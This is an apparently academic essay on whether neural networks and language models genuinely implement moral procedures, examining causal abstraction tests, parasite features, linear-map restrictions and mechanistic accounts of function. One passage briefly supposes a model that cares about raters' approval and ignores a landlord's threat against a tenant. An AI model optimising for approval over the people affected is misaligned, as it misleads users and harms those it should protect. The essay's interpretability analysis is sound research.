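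A different reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that Wu and colleagues took this view in 2024 in defending distributed alignment search against an earlier criticism. They argued that its explanations are useful if they let us predict and control what a network does. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but it doesn't settle how the model reached its verdict. If the person-by-person procedure and a lookup table both had perfect scores, we might be able to change the model's verdicts reliably without knowing whether it ever assessed the act as a harm without consent.

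### When the test cases can't separate the rivals

A wrong explanation can also pass because of the inputs we choose. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a causal model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. The two inputs are equal in every case we consider. A simpler model that traces the output to the wrong input then counts as a valid causal abstraction, because the tests intervene on intermediate results and never include a case where the inputs differ.

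For a moral version, take a network that looks only for the word "blood" and uses a single unit to record whether it appears. Suppose each of our test stories affects only one person, and the word appears exactly when the act harms that person without consent. If we mistake the unit for W1 and swap its value between stories, the verdict always matches the person-by-person procedure's prediction, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. The unit does control the verdict, but it records whether the word appears, not whether the person was harmed without consent.

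A story about a poisoning could expose the mistake, because it describes a harm without consent and needn't mention blood. But researchers often test only the cases a model gets right, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did with their 1,000 sentence pairs. The network would wrongly permit the poisoning, so this filter would remove the story we most need.

A commenter on the post points out that models often learn rules that work for typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The commenter argues that we should therefore allow explanations that hold only for some inputs, as long as they state the condition. In the puzzle, the condition would be that the two inputs are equal. The author agrees that adding this condition would make the predictions correct, but denies that it would make the explanation good, even for equal inputs.

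This point seems especially important for moral procedures. If harm without consent always occurred together with the word "blood", a network might forbid such harm by detecting the word. We still wouldn't say that it was responding to the harm.

Another reader argues that every causal explanation depends on its inputs. Whatever inputs we have tested, we can construct a model that behaves the same on all of them and differently on the next. The author accepts this too, and thinks researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

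### Parasite features

Better test cases would expose the mistake about "blood", but they may not help when the translation map connects parts that the network itself keeps apart. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even with linear maps.

A *direction* in a layer is a weighted sum of its activations. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs into two groups, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. Pushing the activations along a *steering direction* changes the output predictably. One direction can do both. For example, a language model might have a direction that separates singular from plural subjects and also determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A *parasite feature* appears when a map joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction, although the two are not connected in this way in the model.

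One thought experiment starts with a language model that writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". We add a unit that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The new unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. But we can choose a translation map with a coordinate halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls the verb. If we replace this coordinate's value in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman, the verb can become plural. The test suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, although the unit that records gender has no effect on the model's output.

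Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has a discriminative direction and a steering direction that aren't parallel, and the inputs are spaced in the right way. Roughly, each group of inputs must form a tight cluster, the clusters must be far enough apart, and no input can lie too close to the point where the output changes. The two directions can concern unrelated things. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

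They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates. These maps are only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, the best such map let the subject's gender control the verb, making the intended form about 17 times more likely relative to the other one, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, at roughly 12 and 13 times, so a rule that allowed only rotations might not exclude parasite features. The same method gave a figure of about 74 times for genuine subject-verb agreement in another model, Pythia-1B.

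No researcher would propose that women take plural verbs, so this parasite is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, and computing whether to carry a one would be a natural way to do it. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If we replace the model's carry value in the first sum with its value from the second, the answer should fall to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found a coordinate that seemed to control it.

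The researchers had several reasons to think that this was a parasite. When they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. A carry should not change a sum by 7, but the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Since the method also worked for these amounts, its success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses the coordinate to carry.

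The geometry was also suspicious. For genuine agreement, the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model writes plural verbs. In the addition task, the activations for sums with and without a carry were clearly separated, but all lay in a region where the answer stays the same. The swap changed the answer only by pushing the activations out of that region, at right angles to the direction that separated the sums.

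None of this shows that Llama has no carry, because it may represent the carry in a way that linear maps can't detect. The deletion test isn't conclusive either, since language models can sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove.

The problem of parasite features extends an earlier dispute. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a steering direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a swap isn't misleading just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore, since a genuine representation may lie partly in such directions. Sutter and colleagues' objection avoids this reply. A parasite can use two directions that are both active when the model runs normally, and it is spurious because the two are causally unrelated.

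### Joining harm to a verdict

The same thing could happen with moral judgment. What follows is an illustration, not an experimental finding.

We can add the disconnected unit from earlier sections, which computes W1, to the network that looks for the word "blood". Let w be this unit's activation and b the "blood" unit's activation. The network forbids the act if b is above one half. We can describe the two activations by w and b − w instead of w and b. This change of coordinates is an invertible linear map, because we can recover b by adding the two new coordinates.

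Suppose the base is a harmless story that doesn't mention blood, so w = 0 and b − w = 0. We take w = 1 from a story about a poisoning and leave b − w alone. When we convert back, b = 1 + 0 = 1, and the network forbids the act. The person-by-person procedure predicts this verdict. The table shows the verdict after each kind of swap into the harmless story, when the correct prediction is always "forbid":

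| What we swap | Source: a stabbing that mentions blood | Source: a poisoning that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The W1 unit alone | permit | permit |
| The "blood" unit alone | forbid | permit |
| The coordinate w, keeping b − w fixed | forbid | forbid |

The poisoning exposes the mistake about the "blood" unit, but the joined coordinate passes with both stories. The network still never uses W1.

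We could test this network on the poisoning and see that its verdict was incorrect. A language model's failure would be harder to detect, because the model might respond to thousands of phrases that usually accompany wrongdoing and so give correct verdicts on nearly all our stories. It might also separate harmful from harmless acts for some other purpose. If another direction steers its answers towards "wrong", a map could combine the two, and swapping "harm" between stories would then change the verdict even if the model itself never connected harm to its verdicts.

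Such a parasite is also harder to recognise from its subject matter in the moral case. Gender shouldn't determine whether an English verb is plural, but harm is relevant to wrongness, so we would hope to find a connection between harm and wrongness in a model that worked its verdicts out.

A useful control would be to repeat the experiment with other variables, training a map to make something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, control the moral verdict. If this worked as well as it did for harm, the result for harm would tell us little. Sutter and colleagues did something similar with short reviews, training a map to make the topic control whether Llama described the sentiment as positive or negative. In reviews the map hadn't seen, switching the topic between food and entertainment made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other, even though the adjectives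 expressing the reviewer's opinion stayed the same.

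## Which mappings should count

Untrained networks and parasite features pass causal tests only with the help of a translation map, so an obvious remedy is to allow fewer maps. We can test each proposed restriction on two examples from earlier sections. The *answer-storing map*, from the proof of the theorem, works out the effect of every swap beforehand. The *copying network* keeps separate copies of H1, C1, H2 and C2 and looks up a memorised verdict in a table, but it still matches the person-by-person procedure if we read W1 off the copies of H1 and C1. A good restriction should exclude both examples and still accept the *two-unit network*, in which one unit computes W1 and another computes W2.

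### Linear maps only

Most interpretability researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. The usual reason is that units in the next layer also start by computing weighted sums. If some weighted sum gives W1, a single unit can compute W1 in one step. The next layer probably can't use W1 if we need a separate deep network to extract it. Neuroscientists apply a similar rule of thumb to brains.

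The rule has a good record. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers have looked for variables this way in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and game playing. They know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension.

Small networks do provide counterexamples. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a series of symbols. Some of the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. In a simplified version with two symbols, the first symbol adds 1 to its own coordinate and the second adds 0.1:

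| Sequence | Coordinate for "a" | Coordinate for "b" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, a | 1.1 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 0.1 |
| b, a | 0.1 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 1.1 |

No weighted sum can identify the second symbol, because it would have to give both sequences ending in "a" a higher total than both sequences ending in "b". But "a, a" scores higher than "b, b" only if the first coordinate has the larger weight, and "b, a" scores higher than "a, b" only if the second does. A non-linear method can recover the symbol by finding the larger coordinate, subtracting 1 from it, and checking which symbol is left. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the outer layer must be peeled off to reach the next. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network no longer stored the second symbol.

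Some apparent counterexamples to linear representation turn out to be linear when the features are defined differently. Researchers first thought that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Others then found a linear representation by testing whether each square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of whether it was black or white.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, as Sutter and colleagues showed with parasite features. In the earlier experiments on untrained networks, they noticed that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn some of the task.

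In the running example, the linear rule excludes the answer-storing map, which is far from linear, and accepts the copying network, which needs no translation. The rule limits how we re-describe the activations, but not how we then read a single value off a group of them.

### A price on complexity

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) ranks rival interpretations of a physical system by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. An interpretation is a pair of functions. One assigns states of an abstract machine to states of the system, and the other specifies which intervention on the system corresponds to each input. Together they must preserve the machine's counterfactuals. The idea is appealing because a short interpretation can contain little of the computation that the system is supposed to perform.

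Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and it depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters it by at most a fixed amount, but for an example as small as ours, that amount could exceed the difference in complexity between the maps we want to compare.

Virtual memory raises another difficulty. A computer that uses it moves data between its chips and its disk while a program runs, so a map that tracks one stored number might be very complicated. We don't want to conclude from this that the computer isn't running the program. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) argues that critics have overstated the complexity of such maps. This seems plausible, since the computer itself has to record where everything is. The reply matters here because a language model is also software.

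Interpretability researchers use rougher measures of a map's complexity, such as its number of layers, and plot interchange accuracy against them. One such curve showed that training lets simpler maps succeed, but it doesn't establish how much complexity is too much. Researchers who used probes debated the same question years earlier. Some compared a probe's score with its score on arbitrary labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Others reported the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, or measured how briefly one could describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never settled on an answer.

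For the running example, an answer-storing map that lists its results needs 240 entries, one for each mismatched combination of cases. With a third person there would be 64 cases and 4,032 entries. The map could instead compute most of its entries by running the person-by-person procedure, which takes only a few lines of code. The map would then be fairly short because it contained the procedure we were looking for.

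One way to deal with this is to compare the map's length with the procedure's. Millhouse similarly discounts an interpretation's complexity according to the complexity of the machine. A map about as long as the procedure could be carrying out the whole procedure itself, so it should count as little evidence that the network implements it.

The copying network falls in between. Its map has to include the steps "H1 and not C1" and "H2 and not C2", while the map for the two-unit network only has to identify two units. Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree, so the two-unit network implements the procedure more fully. This ranking seems right, but it doesn't determine whether the copying network implements the procedure well enough to count. Millhouse considers ways of adding a threshold without endorsing any of them.

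### Natural groupings

In *Triviality Arguments against Functionalism* (2009), Godfrey-Smith requires that the physical states a map groups together resemble one another. Putnam's rock illustrates why, since its states in the first and fifth minutes have nothing in common except that Putnam's map groups them together.

Virtual memory is a more serious problem for this rule than for Millhouse's. The same number can be stored as an electric charge at one moment and as a magnetised spot on a disk the next. A short program might track the change, but the two physical states hardly resemble each other.

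It is also unclear what resemblance means inside a neural network. We could call two activation patterns similar when their values are close, but later layers may respond very differently to close patterns and identically to distant ones. If we instead call two patterns similar when later layers treat them alike, we are again comparing causes and effects, so naturalness adds nothing to that comparison.

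If we use closeness, the rule excludes the answer-storing map, which groups scattered patterns together only because they produce the required output. The rule probably accepts the copying network. The possible values of the copies of H1 and C1 form the corners of a square, and W1 is 1 at one corner and 0 at the other three. A straight line separates that corner from the others, so neither group is especially miscellaneous.

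### Equal information

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a *robust mapping account* in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Its main condition is that a running system's physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states we pair them with. If they carry less, we must have supplied the rest ourselves. If they carry more, we discarded some in making the mapping, and discarding information is often a large part of computing. Anderson and Piccinini say that a system that meets this and some other conditions bears the *physical signature* of the computation.

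They developed the account for physical systems, but we can apply the main condition to activations. Suppose the sixteen cases are equally likely. W1 is 1 in a quarter of them, so learning its value gives us

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits,

where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the two-unit network, the activation of the first unit equals W1, so it also carries 0.81 bits. In the copying network, the copies of H1 and C1 carry 2 bits, because they distinguish a person who consents to a harm from a person whom the act doesn't affect. The answer-storing map uses a coordinate that identifies the whole case, which carries 4 bits. The condition therefore gives the right result in all three cases, which none of the other restrictions has done so far.

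This requirement may be too strict for language models. A coordinate that stands for harm without consent will have a slightly different value in every story. It might be 0.97 in one and 1.02 in another, and precise enough measurements might reveal which story the model had read. The coordinate would then carry more information than the requirement literally allows. We could ignore small differences, as engineers do with the voltages in a chip, but we would first have to find out by experiment which differences matter to the later layers. Chip designers make sure that the differences they ignore don't affect later steps, and nobody has done this for a language model.

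The account also leaves open whether the system has the *function* of performing the computation. Anderson and Piccinini add that requirement when they discuss brains.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues place almost no restrictions on which mappings count as implementation. They think a causal explanation should let us work out how to control a system and what would happen if we changed it. Even the strangest mapping does that if it holds under every possible intervention, so anyone who rejects it as unnatural needs some other reason. They therefore accept the theorem's conclusion that a network can implement every algorithm for its task, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

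They argue that a good explanation should help with cases we haven't tried. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we often want to know how it will change with more training, and we usually can't list everything that belongs to a task. Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If our explanation is that she judges each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

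We can add a third person to the running example, with inputs H3 and C3. There are now 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cases, and the procedure should permit the act in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them. The copying network has no entries for the 48 cases in which the third person is harmed, consents or both, and the answer-storing map has no answers for the new swaps. The two-unit network also fails, because it has no unit for the third person. A language model might do better, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text and so could make the same check for each person a story mentions.

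Accuracy alone might not reveal a failure. A network that ignores the third person gives the wrong verdict only when that person alone is harmed without consent. This happens in 3 × 3 = 9 of the 64 cases, so the network is right in the other 55, or 86%.

Retraining gives a different kind of prediction. Suppose we change the rule so that person 1's consent no longer excuses a harm. The two-unit network only needs its weight on C1 changed from −1 to 0, while the copying network needs three table entries changed. We might therefore expect the two-unit network to learn the new rule faster. Morrison uses this kind of difference to define implementation, and accepts that the algorithm a network implements then depends partly on its learning rule and training data.

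There is some evidence that internal causes help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, would answer new kinds of prompt correctly. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds, and another was to work out which of two named people would receive something.

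Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with a procedure that earlier research found in the model and uses distributed alignment search to locate one of the procedure's intermediate results. The researchers then take that result from the model's run on a new prompt and insert it into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as they should under the procedure, the model probably computed the result properly, so the researchers predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

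The table compares this method with a probe on the last word of the prompt and with the model's own confidence. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Probe | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, familiar format | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.804 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
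| Names, familiar format | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| Names, from another language | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |

The probe outperformed the other methods on familiar price questions, but replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't change the arithmetic, made it much less useful. Counterfactual simulation declined much less. It did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

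However, a cruder version of the method, which looked only at the first few words of the output, scored just 0.624 after the change of currency. High interchange accuracy also didn't guarantee good predictions. Some variables in early layers passed the swap tests but were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computed them easily even when it later made a mistake.

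This is good evidence that variables with a causal role predict better in new cases than variables that only correlate with success. It doesn't show that prediction can separate a genuine map from a contrived one, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and procedures that earlier work had supported. They also needed to know the procedure in advance. For MMLU, an exam that mixes subjects such as law and algebra, they had only a very incomplete procedure, and on familiar questions their causal methods predicted no better than the model's confidence did. Moral judgment is probably more like MMLU than comparing prices.

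Prediction also can't distinguish between two equally general methods. Suppose a model follows a version of the harm-first procedure that works for any number of people and combines each person's harm and consent only at the last step. The person-by-person explanation would predict every verdict correctly. New cases are a good way to catch memorisation, but we still need swaps to find out where the model combines harm and consent.

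### Reading values off a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI combines several of these restrictions to try to work out what a person values. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku assumes we have a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The project aims to derive a goal for an AI from this model by finding each person's values and combining them.

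Ku first looks for the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, which includes its beliefs and preferences. The best candidate is the one that does best on these conditions:

- It matches the brain's causal structure, so that translating before or after the run leads to the same decision.
- It compresses the brain's behaviour, so that it is much shorter than a description of every neuron.
- Its beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability.
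- It is instrumentally rational, meaning that its choices serve its preferences. These include higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide.
- It explains as much of the brain as possible.

The requirement to match causal structure comes from the causal account, and the compression requirement resembles Millhouse's criterion. The conditions on belief and choice are new. They are a version of what philosophers call *charity*, the principle that when interpreting people, we should take them to be as reasonable as the evidence allows.

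Charity is useful because behaviour alone doesn't determine values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018 that a person who wants something and pursues it perfectly behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always makes the worst possible choice. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. We could likewise say that the two-unit network wants to prevent harm done without consent, or that it wants to cause such harm but always makes the worst possible choice. If we interpret the network charitably, we choose the first description.

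This partly presupposes the answer, because charity assumes that the system has preferences and is reasonably good at acting on them. It doesn't assume that the preferences are good. Take the model from an earlier section that predicts raters' approval and ignores the landlord's threat on page 40. We could say that it cares about tenants but overlooks important evidence, or that it cares about approval and makes no mistake. Charity favours the second description, though it is less flattering, because it makes the model more rational. Ku's method is similarly meant to identify a person's values, whatever they turn out to be.

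The more serious problem is that some algorithm always fits best, even if it fits badly, so a system of unrelated habits would still get a set of values. Ku can reasonably assume that adult humans have values, but whether a language model has them is part of what we are trying to find out. We would therefore need a minimum standard of fit for the best algorithm. It would also be better to choose the mapping without appealing to charity, and then test whether the model acts rationally given the preferences we found.

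Ku then moves further from the actual brain by defining a person's *rational* values as those the algorithm would reach if it made better decisions and avoided "distortions". These are changes in value, such as those caused by noise or mere association, that don't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. When a commenter objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, Ku replied that this depends on the person's own standards. Ku's approach may be a sensible way to find out what someone would value on reflection, but it wouldn't show that a language model respects values now. A model that judges acts by the word "blood" isn't computing harm without consent, even if an improved version of it would.

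### One answer or several

Millhouse, Godfrey-Smith, and Anderson and Piccinini all hope for a single standard that applies regardless of what anyone wants to know. A good reason to want one is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we can't test a computational theory of something without knowing what counts as a computation. On this view, a model's moral reasoning is real if the model meets the standard, and its developer, users and critics could all be wrong about whether it does. Millhouse's version also allows moral reasoning to come in degrees.

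*Pluralists* think the right restriction depends on what we are trying to explain. Geiger and colleagues suspect it will differ between brains and artificial networks, and between kinds of task. Curtis-Trudel thinks implementation is relative to a choice of labels, but that there can be good reasons to choose some labels over others.

Suppose three people ask whether a hospital's model really reasons about consent. An engineer who wants to correct its verdicts may be satisfied with any map that gives reliable control. A regulator needs to know what the model will do with patients unlike those in the tests, so the explanation has to generalise. A philosopher asking whether the model deserves credit for a verdict may care about the exact steps and insist on something like equal information. The copying network could satisfy the engineer but not the other two. A pluralist would say that none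 of them is mistaken, because each means something different by "really reasons".

Pluralism makes calling a mapping "real" a weaker claim, but each question still has a factual answer. A company could try several restrictions and announce the one that makes its model look best. Pluralism therefore seems the better view for judging whether a model is safe to rely on only if people state their purpose and restriction before they see the results. Nobody has found a single rule that handles onion representations, virtual memory and parasite features, and the regulator can't delay its decisions until someone does.

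### Evidence both sides could accept

People who disagree about what implementation is can still agree on how to test a claim about it. For the claim that a language model follows the person-by-person procedure, a reasonable standard would have four parts:

1. *Maps fixed in advance.* The researchers name the layer, the kind of map, its maximum size and the rival procedures before they run the swaps. If linear maps fail, they can try others, but they report this and test the new map on fresh data.
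2. *Held-out interventions.* They test the map on swaps between stories it hasn't seen, with new names and settings. They also swap parts of each supposed W1, to check that it isn't a pair of copies.
3. *An untrained-network control.* They run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, and repeat it on the trained model with an irrelevant variable, such as the day of the week.
4. *New kinds of case.* They freeze the map and use it to predict the model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

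For the last part, researchers could find the map with two-person stories about hospitals, then test it on three-person stories about debts. They should include plenty of stories in which only the third person is harmed without consent, since a model that ignores that person would do well on the rest. If the map gives 0 for a third person who has clearly refused, the researchers should predict that the model will wrongly permit the act, then check whether it does.

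## Implementation as a mechanism with functions

Restricting the mappings can exclude contrived matches, but it leaves open what a system's parts are for. That question is central to Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which he set out most fully in *Physical Computation* (2015). He defines a computing system as a mechanism with the function of manipulating *vehicles* by a rule that is sensitive only to differences between portions of the vehicles. A vehicle is whatever carries the values in a computation, such as the voltages in a chip or the activations in a network.

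A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces whatever we want to explain. The function of a mechanism, or of one of its parts, is what it is supposed to do, and not every mechanism has one. The water cycle has interacting parts but, as Coelho Mollo notes in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2019), no purpose, so it can change without failing at anything. A heart that beats at random intervals is failing, even though we can still explain the irregular beat by what each part of the heart does.

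The rule also must not depend on what the vehicles are made of, a requirement called *medium independence*. Digestion isn't computation, because the stomach's function is to make particular chemical changes to food. The two-unit network, however, could perform its function with water levels instead of electrical signals.

These requirements exclude rocks and walls for different reasons. Putnam's rock has no function, and adding a clock and a dial doesn't give it one. Searle's wall has a function, but it holds up a roof through the strength of its bricks rather than through computation.

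Functions also explain what counts as a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a damaged calculator gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, then on the causal account it has computed a different function. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to do what it is for, which is adding.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir objects that the account relies almost entirely on function to exclude things that don't compute. We can describe a stomach without mentioning its chemistry, so medium independence alone doesn't exclude it. We have to add that the stomach's function isn't to carry out the processes in that description, and Shagrir thinks Piccinini gives too little detail about how to tell what a system's function is. For example, if survival is a goal, it's unclear why a galaxy's stability can't contribute to the galaxy's survival. Maley argues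 in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the account fails on either way of understanding medium independence.

These are serious problems for a general theory of what computes, but they matter less here because hardly anyone doubts that a language model computes something. We want to know which procedure it follows, so we need to find the model's parts and work out what they are for.

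### Testing whether something is a part

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a test of whether something is part of a mechanism. It is a part if changing it changes the mechanism's overall activity, and making the mechanism perform that activity changes the part.

Critics replied that the second half of the test is confused. An activity includes what its parts do, so it can't cause what they do, just as speaking a sentence can't cause someone to speak its first half. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, avoid the problem by intervening on the conditions that start the activity and observing how it ends. One of their examples is a worm that backs away when someone taps its head. Four results together would show that a particular neuron is part of the mechanism:

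1. If researchers disable the neuron and tap the head, the worm no longer backs away as usual.
2. If they stimulate the neuron, the worm backs away.
3. If they tap the head and the worm backs away, the neuron fires.
4. The neural activity they produce or prevent is similar in kind and amount to the activity they record after a tap.

The first unit in the two-unit network passes the same test. When a patient refuses a painful operation that doesn't affect person 2, the unit's activation is 1 and the network forbids the operation. If we set the unit to 0, the network permits it. If the patient consents and we set the unit to 1, the network forbids it. When we don't intervene, the unit is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the consent, which are the values we used. The disconnected W1 unit in the network that looks for "blood" also has these activations, but setting it to 0 or 1 doesn't change whether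 the network permits the operation.

The fourth result helps with parasite features. In the earlier example, inserting w = 1 into a harmless story also set the "blood" activation to 1. But when the network reads about a poisoning that involves no blood, w is 1 and the "blood" activation is 0, so the intervention produced a different state from the poisoning. Comparing the intervention only with a stabbing would not have revealed this mismatch, because a stabbing sets both activations to 1. We therefore need to compare several kinds of case.

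Baumgartner and Casini criticise both versions of the test in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revised version reduces being part of a mechanism to lying on a causal path. Craver and colleagues largely accept this description, since they think a part is whatever lies causally between the start and end of an activity. If they are right, the test also fits the causal account, and the mechanistic account mainly adds function.

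### Heads, neurons and directions

A direction can be a part of a mechanism if it passes the test, and a neuron may fail. Attention heads and neurons look like parts because programmers built the network out of them, while a direction looks more like our own way of describing the network. But Craver and colleagues deny that mechanisms have to follow the boundaries of objects, and give riverbank erosion as an example of a mechanism that doesn't. In the toy network that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, a direction stored the first input, though neither unit did.

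Naming a group of units isn't enough to make it a part of the mechanism. In the copying network, the copies of H1 and C1 have no joint effect until the lookup table uses all four copies at once. The network's working parts are the four copies and the table, and none of them combines one person's harm with that person's consent. On the mechanistic account, we can therefore deny that this network implements the person-by-person procedure, even though we can read W1 off the copies of H1 and C1.

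On this account, a mechanism is always a mechanism for some activity. Craver and colleagues write that there is no mechanism of the worm, only of the things it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly describes the search for a mechanism as starting from the behaviour that needs explaining. One neuron could therefore belong both to the mechanism for moral verdicts and to the one that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as our lungs help us both to breathe and to speak.

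However, the effects of removing a part are harder to interpret when other abilities also depend on it. If a model can't follow a story after we remove an attention head, its moral verdicts will get worse too, but this doesn't show that the head assesses harm. Researchers should check that the removal leaves unrelated abilities intact.

The test can also miss genuine parts. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the axle on which the pedals turn. The bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't change it. Similarly, the threshold of one half in the two-unit network stays the same in every case, but the verdict depends on it. Craver and colleagues therefore claim only that passing their test is sufficient for being a part.

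### Removal and restoration

A backup can also hide what a part does. If a surgeon removes one of a patient's kidneys, the other compensates, and a test of kidney function may show no change. Similarly, when an act harms both people without their consent, the two-unit network still forbids it if we remove the first unit, because the second unit is enough. Over all sixteen cases, removing either unit alone causes 3 mistakes, but removing both causes 7, one more than the two separate removals combined. The extra mistake is the case in which both people are harmed without consent.

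Some backups start working only after other parts of a network are damaged. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of naming which of two people receives something. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over. Until then, the original heads had been doing this work, with the backup heads in reserve.

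Restoration can detect parts that removal misses. Researchers run the network on an altered case, put back one activation from the original case, and see whether the original verdict returns. For instance, if we alter the act that harms both people so that it harms neither, restoring either unit alone makes the network forbid the act again.

But restoration misses parts that work only in combination. Suppose that in the original case a patient refuses a painful operation, and in the altered case the patient consents to a painless one. "Removing" a part here means replacing its value with the one from the altered case:

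| Part | Original case, after removal | Altered case, after restoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W1 unit in the two-unit network | permit | forbid |
| Copy of H1 in the copying network | permit | permit |
| Copy of C1 in the copying network | permit | permit |
| Both copies in the copying network | permit | forbid |

Removing parts shows that the copying network needs both copies, while restoring either copy alone has no effect. In the two-unit network, restoring a single part is enough because that part already combines harm with refusal. Using both methods therefore helps show how the parts work together.

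The replacement value matters too. If we had removed the copy of C1 by setting it to 0, as researchers often do, nothing would have changed, because 0 already meant that the patient refused.

### Where a network's functions come from

All this tells us what a part does. Philosophers disagree about what makes it *for* doing that.

In ordinary computers, the designers' intentions plausibly determine each component's function. Coelho Mollo points out that engineers begin with a blueprint for the logic and then choose materials that can carry it out, so they know what each component is for. Nobody drew up such a blueprint for the units of a language model. A company may intend the model as a whole to give morally acceptable answers, but that intention doesn't determine whether any part of the model has the function of assessing harm.

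Piccinini defines a function as a stable contribution to an organism's goals, including those people have when they use a tool. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he adds that a system can have the function of computing without representing anything. He rejects theories that base function on history because he thinks computation depends on what a system can do now. On his view, if a network got its weights by chance, its parts could have the same functions as those of a trained network with the same weights.

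This is difficult to apply to language models because people's goals conflict. The landlord from an earlier section wants to keep a deposit after threatening his tenant. A part of the model that detects threats helps the tenant but not the landlord, so we can't say what the part is for until we decide whose goals count.

### The same network in two hospitals

If functions depend on people's goals, they depend on the network's surroundings. In *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, Jens Harbecke and Oron Shagrir argue that even which computation a system performs depends on its surroundings. They imagine a man who directs aircraft on the ground. He raises one arm when he hears a beep in one ear of his headphones, and both arms when he hears beeps in both. At an airport, pilots move forward only when both arms are up, so he computes "and". On an aircraft carrier, helicopter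 pilots take off again if they see at least one raised arm, so he computes "or". His brain, headphones and arms work the same way in both places.

We can adapt this to the two-unit network by having it output the sum of its two activations, which is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose one hospital blocks an operation when the sum is at least 1, and another blocks it only when the sum is 2. In the first hospital, the network checks whether the operation harms anyone without consent. In the second hospital, it checks whether the operation harms both people without consent, so a patient who refuses alone has no protection.

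One could reply that the network computes the same total in both hospitals, which apply different rules to it. This seems to describe the example well, but it also means that the network doesn't forbid anything by itself, so nobody could tell from its weights alone which moral procedure governs the operations.

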